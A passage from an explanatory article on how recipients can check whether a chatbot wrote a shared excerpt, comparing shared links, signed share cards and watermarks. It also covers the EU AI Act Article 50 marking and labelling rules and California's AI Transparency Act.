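| What a recipient wants to know | Shared link | Signed share card | Watermark |
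|---|---|---|---|
| Did this chatbot write it? | Yes, if the page is on the company's site | Yes, if the record is intact | Probably, if the passage is long |
| Is something missing? | Often visible from the messages around it | Only if the card gives the information | Can't tell |
| Is it accurate? | Sources may help | Sources may help | Can't tell |

The wording of a check affects whether it seems to endorse the claim. A green tick with "Verified" beside the coffee sentence would, while "ChatGPT wrote these words on 5 March 2026" wouldn't. Experiments on AI labels have produced conflicting results about how readers react to them, so even the second wording needs testing.

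Signing could do more to show that an excerpt is incomplete. A company could hash each sentence of an answer separately and sign the ordered list of hashes. The sharing tool would attach the list to each excerpt, and software could then confirm, for example, that a sentence was the second of six and that the other five were missing. The recipient wouldn't know what the missing sentences said, but would know to ask for them. No major chatbot appears to offer this, and it would have the same trouble with screenshots as other signed records.

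### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came on the market on or after that date. An amendment gave older systems until 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both. According to Cobalt, another law firm, answers already circulating before August don't need marks, so old screenshots will stay unmarked, although the European Commission recommends marking older answers where technically feasible.

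Readers can't see a machine-readable mark, so someone who receives a pasted sentence may see nothing to suggest that a chatbot wrote it, even if the company has complied fully. Under other parts of Article 50, chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. Text under genuine human editorial control is exempt, and the Act doesn't treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers", the group with the labelling duty. A newspaper that publishes a chatbot's unchecked answer about vaccines must therefore label it, but a woman who sends her family an answer about a painkiller doesn't have to.

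The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. It generally asks AI companies to use several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss writes that the Commission hasn't found any single technique that meets the Act's standards, so companies need a combination such as attached data and watermarks. A screenshot loses attached data but keeps the words, so a watermark in the wording can survive. Attached data can mark a text that is too short to watermark, but neither method works for a screenshot of one sentence.

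The Commission also approved guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after translation and formal adoption. The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers the translations. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means, as William Fry points out. Companies that break Article 50's rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

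California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. These duties do not cover text, so a chatbot's written answer about coffee needs no mark under this law. A 2025 amendment moved the starting date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rules.

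From 1 January 2027, the amendment will also require large online platforms to check content for provenance data in widely used formats, let users inspect that data and avoid knowingly removing it where technically feasible. This should help a signed share card keep its record when someone posts it, but an ordinary screenshot of a chatbot's answer will usually have no record of the chatbot for the platform to display.
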